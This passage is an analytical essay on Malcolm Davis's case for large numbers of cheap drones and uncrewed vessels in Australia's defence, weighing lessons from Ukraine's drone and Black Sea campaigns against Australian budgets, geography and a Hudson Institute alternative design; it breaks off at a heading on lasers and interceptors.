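# Malcolm Davis on the lessons of Ukraine's drone war for Australia

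## Malcolm Davis and his case for a larger, cheaper force

Malcolm Davis is a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank founded in 2001 that describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its reports represent their authors' views, not the institute's. Davis writes mostly about what Australia's forces should buy. Baird Maritime, a shipping news site, lists his opinion piece "Lessons from Ukraine war for Indo-Pacific navies" under 19 May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale invasion. In November 2025 he proposed a "wall of drones" across northern Australia in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. A month later, in *Aligning for advantage*, Davis (2025) argued more generally that Australia needs many cheap uncrewed weapons soon, alongside its few expensive ships and aircraft.

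The Australian Defence Force (ADF), made up of the country's navy, army and air force, is small. The Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), the government's ten-year equipment plan, sets a target of 69,000 permanent personnel by the early 2030s. Since 2024 the ADF has followed a "strategy of denial", which means deterring an attack by making it unlikely that an enemy could project force against Australia, above all through the seas and skies to its north. The enemy Davis has in mind is a major power such as China.

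### The drones of the Ukraine war

The main drone of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a vehicle or a soldier. Reconnaissance drones find the targets, and the better ones fly a preset route while the operator watches the camera feed. Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves in the attack. Heavy multirotor drones drop bombs, deep-strike drones attack targets far behind the front, and interceptors target other drones. Some FPV drones now trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link, so the enemy cannot jam them. Ukraine also uses ground robots and, in the Black Sea, uncrewed boats.

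The most recent figures on the scale of drone use come from Oleksandra Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper the Australian Army's research centre published in August 2026. Molloy, an expert on autonomous systems at the University of New South Wales, interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian drone makers and Australian defence officials. Ukraine's forces used up about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and an average of more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2025 rate is nearly three drones a month for every member of the permanent force Australia hopes to have in the 2030s.

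Production grew even faster. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies built about 5,000 drones a year; by 2025, more than 500 companies were building 4.5 million FPV drones a year, some 900 times as many. (Molloy writes "900 per cent", evidently a slip.) According to wartime estimates in the paper, tactical drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment Ukraine damages or destroys and about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties.

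Need drove part of this growth. Molloy notes that shortages of artillery ammunition have at times limited Ukraine's firepower. An interviewee in *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, a companion series on the Army's research blog, the Land Power Forum, says that Ukraine uses drones "largely out of necessity" and would clearly benefit from more conventional weapons. The figures are therefore good evidence that a country can build and lose cheap weapons by the million, but weaker evidence that a country free to choose between drones and conventional weapons should buy them in the same proportions as Ukraine.

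### The argument from numbers

Davis rates the ADF as world class in skill and experience but argues that it lacks mass, meaning enough weapons and platforms to fight in many places and continue after losses. For decades Australia bought small numbers of complex crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. These suited a quieter region or a supporting role in another country's coalition, but not a long war against a major power. Davis writes that Australia has too few of them "to stay in a high-intensity fight for an extended period". The navy, for example, has three destroyers, so losing one would cut that fleet by a third.

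Davis thinks Australia can't afford to expand its force with more crewed platforms, because they are expensive and defence competes with other national priorities for money. Australia also lacks the people, since every extra ship or squadron draws on a small workforce. He therefore argues that the extra numbers have to come from uncrewed systems. If the ADF bought these in volume, at low cost and quickly, it could field a bigger force sooner, keep it forward for longer and risk fewer lives. It could also absorb losses, because such weapons are "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat and replace.

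That argument depends heavily on its conditions, but Davis doesn't say how large a fleet he wants, what the cheap systems would cost or what rate of losses he expects. His report therefore gives readers no way to check whether a large force of cheap systems would cost less than, say, a few more frigates with the same effect. The price of one drone is the wrong measure, because a force that plans to lose drones has to keep buying them. Ukraine's 200,000 a month gives some idea of how many that can mean.

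Davis's workforce argument looks weaker than his cost argument on the evidence from Ukraine. He writes mostly about autonomous systems, which carry out some or all of their task without direct human control, but the FPV drones that make up much of Ukraine's mass are flown by pilots. Molloy argues that the cheaper the drone, the more skill it demands, because it lacks stabilisation and the pilot has to navigate, avoid fire and recognise targets all at once through low-resolution goggles. Ukraine has created new military trades for drone crews and a separate branch of its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, to run them.

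The personnel savings Davis wants depend on one person being able to run several machines. An Air Force concept paper he quotes raises the possibility that autonomy could let fleets grow faster than the number of operators, and in a 2025 demonstration one operator aboard an Australian surveillance aircraft controlled two uncrewed Ghost Bat jets. But Ghost Bats are expensive, and the cheap drones that Ukraine uses in bulk don't yet work that way.

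Davis calls the change he sees in Ukraine "precise mass", a term he took from a 2025 Army paper on Ukraine's lessons for the Pacific by Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general. Ryan was quoting Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official in the Biden administration, who wrote of an age of "precise mass" in Foreign Affairs in October 2024. Horowitz's idea is that armies used to have to choose between many weapons that mostly missed and a few very expensive ones that hit, but inexpensive satellites and advanced commercial technology now let them have large numbers of accurate weapons. He calls this "collapsing the binary between mass and precision". One example is an FPV drone that a pilot flies into the hatch of an armoured vehicle.

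Horowitz's claim, though, is that more actors can now fight this way. Australia's enemies can use precise mass too, and Davis himself describes an autonomous systems "race" in which China is showing off a broad range of new designs. Precise mass is therefore a strong reason for Australia to have cheap drones, but a weaker reason to expect an advantage from them, particularly against a country with a much larger industrial base.

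Davis wants a high–low mix, a force that combines a few advanced, costly systems with many simple, cheap ones. Australia already has the beginnings of the high end in the Ghost Bat, which is meant to fly alongside fighters, and the Ghost Shark, a very large robot submarine. He supports both, but argues that Defence treats uncrewed systems much like its traditional high-end platforms without the crew, and so risks ending up with another small, exquisite fleet. The low end would be a wider range of cheaper machines, in much higher numbers, for all three services. His rule for buying them is "low cost, high volume, rapid acquisition", and he wants designs with short service lives that the ADF can replace instead of maintaining for decades.

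### What the government has budgeted

Davis cites the 2024 investment program as evidence that Defence is moving too cautiously. By his count, it planned between A$16.4 billion and A$21.4 billion for autonomous systems from 2024–25 to 2033–34, of which only A$640 million was approved. Strategic Analysis Australia's *The 2024 Defence investment plan’s key changes* explains that approved money is what the government has agreed Defence can spend. The rest of the planned funding still needs a decision.

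The A$640 million figure is right, but the larger one is almost certainly wrong. Davis cites three pages of the Department of Defence's *2024 Integrated Investment Program* (2024), each with one relevant line in a table, and those lines add up to A$10.2–13.4 billion. Reading the army's line, A$690–890 million, as A$6.9–8.9 billion gives exactly his total. In the Department of Defence's *Television Interview, Sky News Newsday* (2026), Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, put the existing ten-year plan at A$10 billion, which fits the lower sum.

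The error does little to weaken Davis's point, since approved money comes to about 5 or 6 per cent of the plan instead of 3 or 4. If anything, the correct figure would have helped him, because the budget line for the army's small, expendable drones was a tenth of the size he thought.

A low approved share is not as bad a sign as it may seem, however, because large programs often remain plans for a while and are then approved all at once. In the same 2024 program, the army's new landing craft had A$35 million approved out of A$7–10 billion. Two years later, the approved sum was A$8.5 billion.

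The government issued a new strategy and a new program in April 2026, four months after Davis's report. Planning is still based on denial, and the Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy 2026 Integrated Investment Program* page lists the war in Ukraine as one source of its lessons. The program's language is close to Davis's, and describes "cheaper, attritable systems" as having a significant advantage against larger and more expensive platforms. The same three budget lines have changed as follows.

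| Budget line | 2024: approved | 2024: total planned | 2026: approved | 2026: total planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea warfare and uncrewed maritime systems | A$170m | A$5.2–7.2bn | A$1.8bn | A$4.8–5.8bn |
| Army uncrewed tactical systems | A$190m | A$690–890m | A$42m | A$1.5–2bn |
| Air Force uncrewed air systems | A$280m | A$4.3–5.3bn | A$1.1bn | A$6.1–8.1bn |
| Sum | A$640m | A$10.2–13.4bn | A$2.9bn | A$12.4–15.9bn |

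Press reports that month gave two different totals for the new program, A$12–15 billion and A$22 billion. Both come from the government. The first is the official figure for autonomous and uncrewed systems over the decade to 2035–36. A factsheet from the Department of Defence divides its upper end into A$8.1 billion for the air, A$4.5 billion for the sea and A$2.4 billion for the land, and notes that the program's other headings already include this money. (The maritime line in the table is larger because it also covers other undersea warfare equipment.)

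The A$22 billion figure appears in a Department of Defence press release of 21 April, *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026). It covers "drone, counter-drone and autonomous system technologies", including up to A$7 billion for detecting and destroying hostile drones. Adding that A$7 billion to the A$15 billion for drones gives A$22 billion, though the release does not set out the sum. Conroy had blurred the distinction on television a week earlier, when he described the A$15 billion as money for "drones and counter drones". The relevant figure for Davis's argument about mass is A$12–15 billion.

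Approved funding has risen more than fourfold since 2024, to about a fifth of the plan. Nearly all of the increase is for the navy and air force, which have the costly systems. The army's approved funding fell, but each program counts only future spending, so some of the drop may be drones that Defence has already paid for. According to government figures reported in Open Forum's *Send in the drones*, smaller uncrewed systems of every kind will get A$2.2–3.1 billion, also about a fifth of the total.

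Like Davis, Strategic Analysis Australia's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy & investment plan* finds this lopsided. It calls the drone plans "very thin gruel" and criticises the ADF for still buying "small numbers of very expensive uncrewed systems". The 2026 program moved closer to what Davis wants on the amount of money, but not much closer on the mix of systems.

### Drones alongside tanks, ships and fighters

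The 2026 program also pays for 75 Abrams tanks and 129 infantry fighting vehicles. Molloy's figures for destroyed Russian equipment raise the question of why. Molloy's answer is that armies still need to manoeuvre, which means moving forces to break through, seize ground and throw the enemy off balance, rather than wearing the enemy down from a distance. Drones watch the front in Ukraine so closely that a concentration of vehicles quickly draws fire, which in Molloy's judgement has made manoeuvre more dangerous. But a quadcopter can't breach a defended line, push through the gap and hold the ground behind it, so somebody still has to.

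The evidence in the Land Power Forum series is largely about adaptation. Tanks and fighting vehicles on both sides now move in smaller groups, with better camouflage and more help from engineers, and they time their moves to coincide with jamming. Drones have often seemed decisive for a period, only for jamming, physical barriers and air defence to make them less effective until something like the fibre-optic drone restored their advantage.

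It is hard to say how much of this is a finding and how much is a forecast. One of Molloy's interviewees says that manoeuvre requires an army to concentrate its forces, "and now you can't". The same person thinks armies should manoeuvre anyway and calls how to do it "the real question". Molloy also recalls that people said machine guns, precision weapons and air power would each end manoeuvre. Those predictions were wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the latest one but doesn't prove it wrong.

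The main difficulty for Davis's case is cost. If an army still needs its armour, and the armour can only move under the protection of jammers, smoke, decoys and drone defences, the army has to buy all of that as well as the drones. The low end of the high–low mix is then added to the high end, so the force as a whole may become more expensive even if each drone is cheap.

Davis does not propose replacing crewed forces with drones, which is the kind of plan Molloy's objection would defeat. He recommends keeping "traditional crewed platforms" and adding large numbers of low-cost systems to work with them. His report includes a scene set in 2035 in which people are present throughout. An F-35A fighter leads a flight of Ghost Bats over the Arafura Sea, autonomous aircraft operate from the decks of the navy's big landing ships, and robot vehicles carry supplies to special forces on an island.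 Davis opposes making the ADF larger by buying more crewed platforms.

Davis does not say which crewed program, if any, should shrink to pay for the drones. Over the coming decade, the Department of Defence plans to spend A$71–96 billion on nuclear-powered submarines and their bases and A$52–65 billion on the surface fleet, compared with A$12–15 billion on all uncrewed systems. To make a serious shift towards cheaper systems, the government would probably have to take money from the submarines or the surface fleet, or spend more on defence.

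## What the Black Sea war means for Australia's navy

Davis drew his first naval lessons from the loss of the Moskva, the cruiser that led Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. He published them four weeks later in The Strategist as *Lessons from Ukraine war for Indo-Pacific navies* (2022), which Baird Maritime then reprinted. In his account, Ukraine most likely hit the ship with two Neptune anti-ship missiles fired from the coast, and may also have used a TB-2, a large Turkish-made drone, to distract its air defences. Davis thought the distraction "likely proved vital", though he suspected that the Moskva's defences also coped badly with fast, low-flying missiles. The rest of the fleet then moved further out to sea, beyond the missiles' range.

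Davis warned against concluding that surface warships are obsolete. Anti-ship missiles had sunk warships before the war in Ukraine, including HMS Sheffield in the 1982 Falklands War. He was more worried about a large attack on a small group of expensive ships. A modern warship carries its missiles in vertical launch cells, tubes set into the deck, and Davis wrote that crews can't reload them at sea. An enemy with enough missiles and loitering munitions can make the ship fire until the cells are empty. After that it is "effectively defenceless" and might as well return to port.

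The Moskva is not an example of this, since two missiles seem to have been enough to sink it. It was also old and had no escorts, as *The Future of Seapower*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out. The Red Sea is a better test. US warships there and in the eastern Mediterranean engaged Houthi missiles about 400 times, and no missile hit a warship. But in 15 months the Red Sea operations used about 180 interceptors of a kind the US Navy had been buying at 125 a year. The Houthis could fire only small volleys. In wargames by CSIS and others, China's much larger volleys overwhelm ships' defences and push fleets back hundreds of miles.

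Davis proposed building many small missile-armed vessels and scattering them, alone or in small squadrons, among the region's islands. Expendable drones would find targets for them, and uncrewed boats would act as "small arsenal ships" carrying missiles and loitering munitions. He also wanted early attacks on the enemy's "kill chain", the sensors and communications links that let it find, track and hit a ship. He expected this fight to take place in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum. If the attacks succeeded, large warships could move in closer.

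Small vessels also have the launch-cell problem, because a corvette carries fewer missiles than a destroyer and must also return to port to reload. Their advantage is that an enemy has to find many of them and gains less from sinking each one. But a scattered fleet depends heavily on the links between its sensors and weapons, and an enemy following the reasoning in Davis's article would attack those links first.

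### From small warships to uncrewed vessels

By January 2024 Davis was putting more emphasis on uncrewed vessels. In The Strategist's *Taking robots and AI to war at sea* (2024) he argued that a navy of 12 surface warships and eight nuclear-powered submarines would be too small, partly because only two or three of the submarines would be available at any time. Parts of the existing fleet were already ageing or short of people, so he wanted small teams to manage "significant numbers" of uncrewed craft. Artificial intelligence would do more of the routine work, while people would supervise and keep authority over lethal force. He also urged the government to consider arming the craft.

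In his proposals of late 2025, Davis names the Bluebottle, Speartooth and Sea Archer. The Bluebottle is a boat from the Sydney company Ocius that runs on sun, wind and waves. It already patrols the country's northern waters, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. Speartooth is an uncrewed submarine from C2 Robotics in Melbourne, smaller than the Ghost Shark. Sea Archer is an 11.3-metre boat that the American company Leidos showed in Sydney in November 2025.

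In The Strategist's *How Australia could build a northern wall of drones*, Davis would use the Bluebottle for surveillance and proposes "large swarms" of Sea Archers, which could carry weapons. Speartooth has a range of 2,000 km, and he thinks Australia could buy it in large numbers at relatively low cost. Together the vessels would track a naval force approaching Australia and, if necessary, attack it or its forward bases. In his December report, Davis adds that the boats could relay communications to the underwater craft. He calls the decision to arm such systems "a key step" and notes that the navy seems to be leaving it for the longer term.

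The government has since gone furthest on surveillance. In March 2026 it announced an expansion of the Bluebottle fleet from 15 to 55. In *Australia steps up reliance on uncrewed surface vessels*, Davis called this an important step that "must not be the last". In October the government unveiled payloads for the Bluebottle, Speartooth and Ghost Shark (Defence Ministers, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, 2026), and by November it was preparing the Bluebottle to hunt submarines (Arthur, *Australia preps Bluebottle USV for submarine-hunting role*, 2026). Payloads can be sensors or weapons, so it remains unclear whether Australia will have the armed swarms Davis wants.

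### Ukraine's campaign with uncrewed boats

Davis's 2025 article presents Ukraine's naval drones as a model. Ukraine had almost no navy left when it developed them. It had scuttled its one major warship in February 2022 to stop Russia from capturing it. The standard weapon is a small boat full of explosives that an operator steers into its target by remote control. In October 2022, a group of these boats got deep into the harbour at Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's main base in occupied Crimea, and attacked its flagship. Another attack in July 2023 hit the bridge that links Crimea to Russia. In February and March 2024, the boats sank three Russian warships, which the Kyiv Independent lists as the missile boat Ivanovets, the large landing ship Caesar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov.

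Ukraine then found other uses for the boats. In *Small Craft, Big Impact*, Kirichenko describes how boats with heat-seeking missiles shot down two Russian helicopters at the end of 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. A boat costs about US$250,000 and a jet about US$50 million. Some boats now carry small FPV drones and launch them at radars and air defences on the Crimean coast.

Most of the Russian fleet withdrew from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, 300 miles to the east, and Ukraine resumed exporting grain by sea. But Russia has adapted. The head of Ukraine's navy told Kirichenko that his drone boats used to enter Sevastopol Bay easily but now face several rings of detection and defence. Russian ships have thermal cameras for spotting the boats at night, harbours have barriers, and the boats' success rate has fallen. Russia is also building its own drone boats.

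The most striking case since then happened outside the Black Sea. On 22 November 2026 Ukrainian boats sank the Merkury, a Russian corvette that entered service only in 2023, in the Libyan port of Benghazi, where it had spent several days refuelling and resupplying. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had used seven boats, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the defenders destroyed at least four and that two got through. It also reported that the boats came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya, but Altman and Rogoway could not confirm whether they started from land or from a ship in *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (2026).

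CSIS had said to watch for a successful attack outside the Black Sea, because it would alert other navies to the danger. The Merkury attack shows that the method can work elsewhere. But the target was a docked ship whose position Ukraine knew, and if the Associated Press is right, the attackers had a base in the same country.

### Boats, missiles and mines

*One Tool Among Many* (Amyot-Ariya 2026), an analysis for the Center for Maritime Strategy, sorts Russia's Black Sea losses up to May 2026 by weapon and ship size. Uncrewed boats made the most strikes and sank some large ships, mostly in port or near a coast, but anti-ship missiles were the most effective weapon for both hitting and sinking warships of more than 1,000 tonnes. Aerial drones destroyed nine vessels of under 100 tonnes and none above that size, though they damaged larger ships and distracted their defences.

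CSIS likewise credits missiles with six of the eight major surface ships that Ukraine destroyed, and boats with two. It says boats also destroyed about half a dozen small vessels, which probably explains much of the gap between its figure of two and higher counts, such as the ten that a former adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry cited to Kirichenko.

Amyot-Ariya concludes that uncrewed boats "are not ship killers". That seems too strong now, because the 1,800-ton Merkury sank six months after his data end, but one more sinking doesn't overturn the comparison. If anything, the count of losses understates the effect of missiles, since Russian ships have kept out of their range. It probably understates the effect of mines even more. He includes mines among the weapons that hindered the fleet, but minefields work largely by keeping ships away, which a count of losses doesn't measure.

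The boats could also reach the Russian fleet after it had moved beyond the range of Ukraine's coastal missile batteries. In *A Navy of Necessity*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, Clare (2025) describes them as "range extenders" for Ukraine's anti-ship weapons. RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine's Success in the Black Sea* argues that only uncrewed vessels could have kept the fleet at bay.

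These findings are consistent if the missiles made the western Black Sea too dangerous for large ships and the boats extended the threat to the ports in the east. That supports Davis's 2022 plan, in which drones find targets and missiles destroy most of them, more than it supports using swarms of explosive boats on their own. His later proposals also fit if the uncrewed vessels carry missiles or work with something that does. He doesn't say how many missiles that would take, and the missiles may well cost more than the boats.

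### Denial without control

Sea denial means stopping an enemy from using an area of sea, while sea control means securing one's own use of it. The Strategist's *Why navies still matter in the age of drones* (2026) argues that Ukraine achieved only denial. Russia's navy left the exposed parts of the Black Sea, but Ukraine does not control them, and trade continues because both countries need it and have settled into "a truce of sorts". On this view, drones can harass shipping but can't guarantee its safety.

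Others give the boats more credit for reopening the grain route, but the route was unusually easy to protect. According to a Lowy Institute commentary on Britain's plans for uncrewed warships, Ukraine's grain ships stayed close to the coast on their way to the Turkish Straits, and Ukraine could bring in weapons and supplies over its land borders. Britain is an island that moves nearly 90 per cent of its freight by sea, so it needs to control the sea as well as deny it to an enemy. Australia has no land borders, and its trade routes are much longer.

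Davis can fairly reply that Australia's strategy calls for denial, which succeeds if an enemy fleet can't safely approach the north, even if Australia doesn't control the water. But by Davis's own summary, the strategy also requires the ADF to defend the shipping lanes that connect Australia to the world. Bluebottles could help by watching the lanes, and Sea Archers might add some firepower, but escorting merchant ships over thousands of kilometres still requires frigates and destroyers. Davis would keep those ships, which answers the objection in principle, but Australia would then have to pay for both the warships and the drones.

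### The problem of distance

Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the US Navy's assessment chief, gives the best-known statement of the distance problem in Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy*. Ukraine can launch a boat quickly from a wooded shore into an enclosed sea, where it doesn't have far to go. A boat crossing the Pacific has nothing to hide behind and may be under observation throughout. Sasse adds that an uncrewed vessel travelling with a US carrier group would need speed, long range, 30 days' endurance and a low price, and that these requirements are "violently opposed". A vessel with the first three starts to look like a frigate. He isn't against uncrewed vessels as such, and a colleague at the same conference expected the navy to have thousands of small ones in the Pacific by 2030.

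Davis's proposals address much of this. The US Navy would have to cross an ocean to reach China, but under a strategy of denial the enemy does most of the travelling. Australia's boats could wait among the islands and straits to the north and wouldn't have to keep up with a carrier. Davis also divides the work between vessels, so no single design needs everything on Sasse's list. The Bluebottle can stay at sea without fuel, Speartooth travels underwater, and Sea Archer could carry weapons.

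Endurance still seems to raise the price of even a small boat. Shephard Media's *Uncrewed fleets emerge as AUKUS nations' answer to capability interval* puts the March 2026 investment in Bluebottles at A$176 million. If that pays only for the 40 extra boats, each costs about A$4.4 million (US$3.1 million), roughly 12 times as much as a Ukrainian attack boat. The comparison is inexact because the Bluebottle is meant to patrol and come back.

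Range looks manageable for some of the vessels. CSIS says Ukraine's boats travel 200 to 400 miles, and Speartooth's range of 2,000 km is about three times the longer distance. Davis gives no range for Sea Archer. Baird Maritime's *Small, smart, many* notes that Sea Archer uses the same autonomy system as the Sea Hunter, a larger American vessel that sailed from San Diego to Sydney in 2023. That voyage took place in peacetime, however, and Sasse is concerned about an enemy who is watching and can shoot.

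Finding the target is probably harder than reaching it. Ukraine's boats have done best against ships in port or close to shore, where Ukraine could locate them before launching. Davis mainly wants to stop a fleet moving through open water, and the Black Sea war provides the least evidence that this can be done. His plan relies on satellites, patrolling Bluebottles and communications that survive jamming. He recognises that it needs "resilient networking", but he doesn't show that the network would withstand the kind of attack on the kill chain he recommended in 2022.

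Strikes on an enemy's forward bases are much more like what Ukraine has done. But Australia's boats would have to make the long crossing themselves or start from another country's territory, as Ukraine's seem to have done in Libya. CSIS similarly concludes that the United States would need an ally or partner to provide a base closer to China. Davis doesn't discuss where Australia would launch such attacks from.

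The attacks in Sevastopol and Benghazi also suggest that Australia's navy, which has three destroyers and few bases, could be vulnerable in port. CSIS recommends that navies harden their anchorages against uncrewed boats and submarines, and notes that Japanese midget submarines got into Sydney Harbour in the Second World War and sank a ship. Davis writes about protecting northern bases from aerial drones, but neither his 2022 article nor his 2025 proposals include a defence against uncrewed boats like Ukraine's.

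## A layered drone defence for northern Australia

The uncrewed vessels are the seaward part of the "wall of drones" that Davis proposed in The Strategist in November 2025. He took the idea from Ukraine's drone line, which Mick Ryan describes as a fire zone 10 to 15 km deep. Many armed drones patrol it and attack the Russian forces they detect. Davis credits the drone line with causing heavy Russian casualties and defending key parts of the front.

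Australia couldn't copy Ukraine's drone line directly. Ukraine's drones fly short distances over land to attack troops and vehicles, but an enemy would approach Australia across hundreds of kilometres of sea. Davis therefore wants long-range, long-endurance drones with a forward presence over water. He would still have armed drones patrol a zone, but their main job would be to intercept aircraft, missiles and other drones. The drone line's record against ground forces is weak evidence that drones could do this.

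### From Ghost Bats to ground defences

Ghost Bats would form the outer layer, carrying sensors, long-range air-to-air missiles and electronic attack equipment to jam or deceive an enemy's radars and radios. The air force gives the aircraft's range as more than 3,700 km, but this is its ferry range, the distance it can fly one way. Because the aircraft must return from a mission, Davis estimates its combat radius at between a third and a half of that, or 1,200–1,850 km.

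Davis thinks Ghost Bats flying from Tindal, an air base in the Northern Territory, could reach the Molucca Sea and the Bismarck Sea, north of Papua New Guinea. This looks optimistic. The middle of the Molucca Sea is roughly 1,750 km from Tindal and the middle of the Bismarck Sea more than 2,000 km, so even on his higher estimate a Ghost Bat would have little fuel to spare at the first and would fall short of the second. Refuelling in the air would help, and he suggests using the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed tanker. RNZ's *Could NZ plug into Australian 'drone wall' to keep China at bay?* (2025), based on an interview with Davis, puts the outer layer's reach at 2,800 km, well beyond his estimate without refuelling.

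A larger number of cheaper drones would fly behind the Ghost Bats, over the Arafura and Timor seas, to intercept whatever got through. Some would carry weapons, and others would do surveillance or electronic warfare. Davis calls this layer the "mainstay" of the wall and wants its aircraft to be expendable, with a single role each. F-35A and F/A-18F fighters would fly closer to Australia as a last line of defence in the air. They would also manage the drones, together with Wedgetail early-warning aircraft and crewed tankers.

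Ground-based missiles and counter-drone weapons would protect the most important sites. Davis would use them against targets that he thinks the drones may be unable to stop, such as ballistic missiles and fast cruise missiles, as well as small drones launched from civilian vessels offshore. In September 2026 the government announced A$2.4 billion to modernise air and missile defence, according to *Australia announces $1.7bn investment to boost air and missile defence* (Singsit, 2026).

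Davis wants communications to run over a mesh network, in which messages can take many routes, using both military and commercial satellites. He also follows Ryan in treating drones and electronic warfare (EW) as complementary and evolving together. He quotes Ryan, who finds it hard to imagine a drone wall "without an accompanying EW Wall". An enemy would presumably build an EW wall too, and Davis doesn't say what the forward drones would do if they lost contact.

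The wall could also "rapidly shift to a strike role", with cheap drones attacking ships and forward bases alongside the uncrewed vessels. This is hard to reconcile with the single-role aircraft he wants in the middle layer. A drone that only carries air-to-air missiles can't sink a ship, so Australia would need either more versatile drones, which cost more, or a separate fleet for strikes.

### The price of the middle layer

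Davis estimates that a Ghost Bat costs US$8–10 million and an F-35 about US$88 million, so roughly nine to eleven Ghost Bats cost as much as one fighter. But he says a Ghost Bat is too expensive to be expendable. The plan therefore depends on the middle layer to absorb losses, and he doesn't say which aircraft would fill that layer, how many would be needed or what they would cost.

In *Beyond the buzzwords*, Keirin Joyce (2025), who writes from within the ADF, supports the Ghost Bat program but warns that the parts of such aircraft are still expensive. The Ghost Bat and two American equivalents all use a jet engine that costs about US$1 million. Advanced sensors and air-to-air missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and sometimes millions. Joyce writes that "true mass generation will remain difficult to achieve" until new manufacturing methods bring these prices down.

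A middle-layer drone with one of those engines and two US$500,000 missiles would cost US$2 million, excluding the airframe, sensors and data link. A hundred would cost at least US$200 million, a little more than two F-35s, so Davis may well be right that drones are a cheaper way to add numbers than crewed fighters.

But each US$500,000 missile would cost at least ten times as much as a Shahed. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven strike drone, costs no more than US$50,000, according to The Strategist's *To beat cheap drones, Australia must make cheap interceptors* (2026). Spending US$500,000 might be worthwhile to shoot down a bomber, but Davis also wants the wall to stop swarms of drones.

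Single-role drones would save some money, because one could carry the radar while others carried only missiles. Using propellers would avoid the cost of jet engines, but propeller-driven drones would struggle to catch fast cruise missiles, and neither change would reduce the cost of the drones' own missiles.

### The Hudson Institute's alternative

In the same month as Davis's report, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published another design for defending northern Australia. *Pickets, Pouncers, and Protectors* (Clark and Byrd, 2025) bases its design on two tabletop exercises with American, Japanese and Australian officers and officials. The players had about A$8.5 billion to spend on uncrewed systems and fought a war set in 2035 in which the United States and Japan were too busy elsewhere to help.

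Clark and Byrd think a strategy of denial is probably beyond Australia's means. They calculate that countering an air campaign against the north would take a dozen frigates or destroyers and nearly 100 fighters, which would tie up both fleets. They instead propose "cost imposition", which means threatening an attacker with enough losses or delay to make the attack not worth it. They expect this to work because Australia is unlikely to be a vital interest for any attacker, though they acknowledge that defenders often underestimate what an aggressor will accept. A drone wall with gaps would serve this aim better than it would serve denial.

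Their forces also come in layers. Uncrewed "pickets" detect the enemy far from Australia and make small attacks, crewed and uncrewed "pouncers" strike from longer range, and crewed "protectors" mostly stay near home. The main air threat in their analysis is a bomber carrying cruise missiles with a range of more than 1,850 km. Australian fighters have a combat radius of only about 1,100 km, so the bomber can fire from beyond their reach. Combat drones would cover the remaining distance. Fighters would carry some of them part of the way, and Ghost Bats could fly alongside.

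Each fighter patrol would need three or four fighters, about eight combat drones, and two or three aircraft to maintain an early-warning orbit. Clark and Byrd estimate that covering every likely bomber route could take about a dozen of these packages. A dozen would require about 96 combat drones, which would cost less than US$1 billion even if they were all Ghost Bats. They would also require 24 to 36 early-warning aircraft, while Australia has six.

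MQ-9B drones could do some of the early-warning work, but Davis's wall would still rely on the same Wedgetails and tankers. This is a serious problem because Australia might run out of these crewed support aircraft long before it ran out of money for drones. The Stingray would relieve the tankers but not the Wedgetails.

Clark and Byrd propose only 30 combat drones and compensate with deception. They would put a few real air-defence launchers and more decoys on uncrewed vessels. The real launchers could fire missiles with ranges from about 20 km to more than 185 km. An enemy that couldn't tell which launchers were real, or which missiles they carried, would have to assume the longest range for every launcher. This should push its bombers into a few open lanes, where the fighters and drones could concentrate. Davis's plan has no comparable way to reduce the area it must cover.

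The exercises also raise doubts about relying on small, cheap drones. One team started with mostly large uncrewed systems, another with small ones and a third with a mixture. Halfway through, they could choose again within the same budget, and their choices converged on larger systems with a modest number of small ones. Small systems lacked the endurance to operate far from home unless something bigger carried them. Davis's middle-layer drones could be cheap without being tiny, but they would have to stay over the Timor Sea for hours, which would make them more expensive.

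Two exercises can't settle the matter, and the Hudson Institute chose the systems and estimated their prices. The exercises also didn't model communications jamming or examine long-term maintenance in detail. Both omissions probably made uncrewed forces look better than they would in a real war, which is reason for caution about Davis's design as well as Hudson's.

### An attack from inside the wall

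On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five bases across Russia in Operation Spider's Web. Joyce, Vicino and colleagues write in *Lessons for the ADF from Operation Spider's Web* that Ukraine spent more than 18 months preparing the attack. Ukraine hid quadcopters loaded with explosives in transportable huts, moved the huts close to the bases and launched the drones from there. They write that the attack destroyed around a third of Russia's strategic strike fleet, which is at the high end of estimates.

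Davis uses the operation to argue that Australia must protect its northern air and naval bases, its fuel and energy sites, and the Jindalee radar network. Jindalee can detect ships and larger aircraft more than 1,850 km away, so any northern defence would lose much of its early warning without it. In April 2026 he also cited the large numbers of unidentified drones that had flown the month before over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to nuclear-capable B-52 bombers.

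Most of the drone wall would do nothing against this kind of attack. Quadcopters launched from a truck outside Tindal would already be behind the Ghost Bats, the middle layer and the fighters, so only the defences at the base could stop them. Some of those defences can be very simple. Joyce and colleagues mention camouflage and physical barriers alongside advanced weapons.

### Lasers or cheap interceptors

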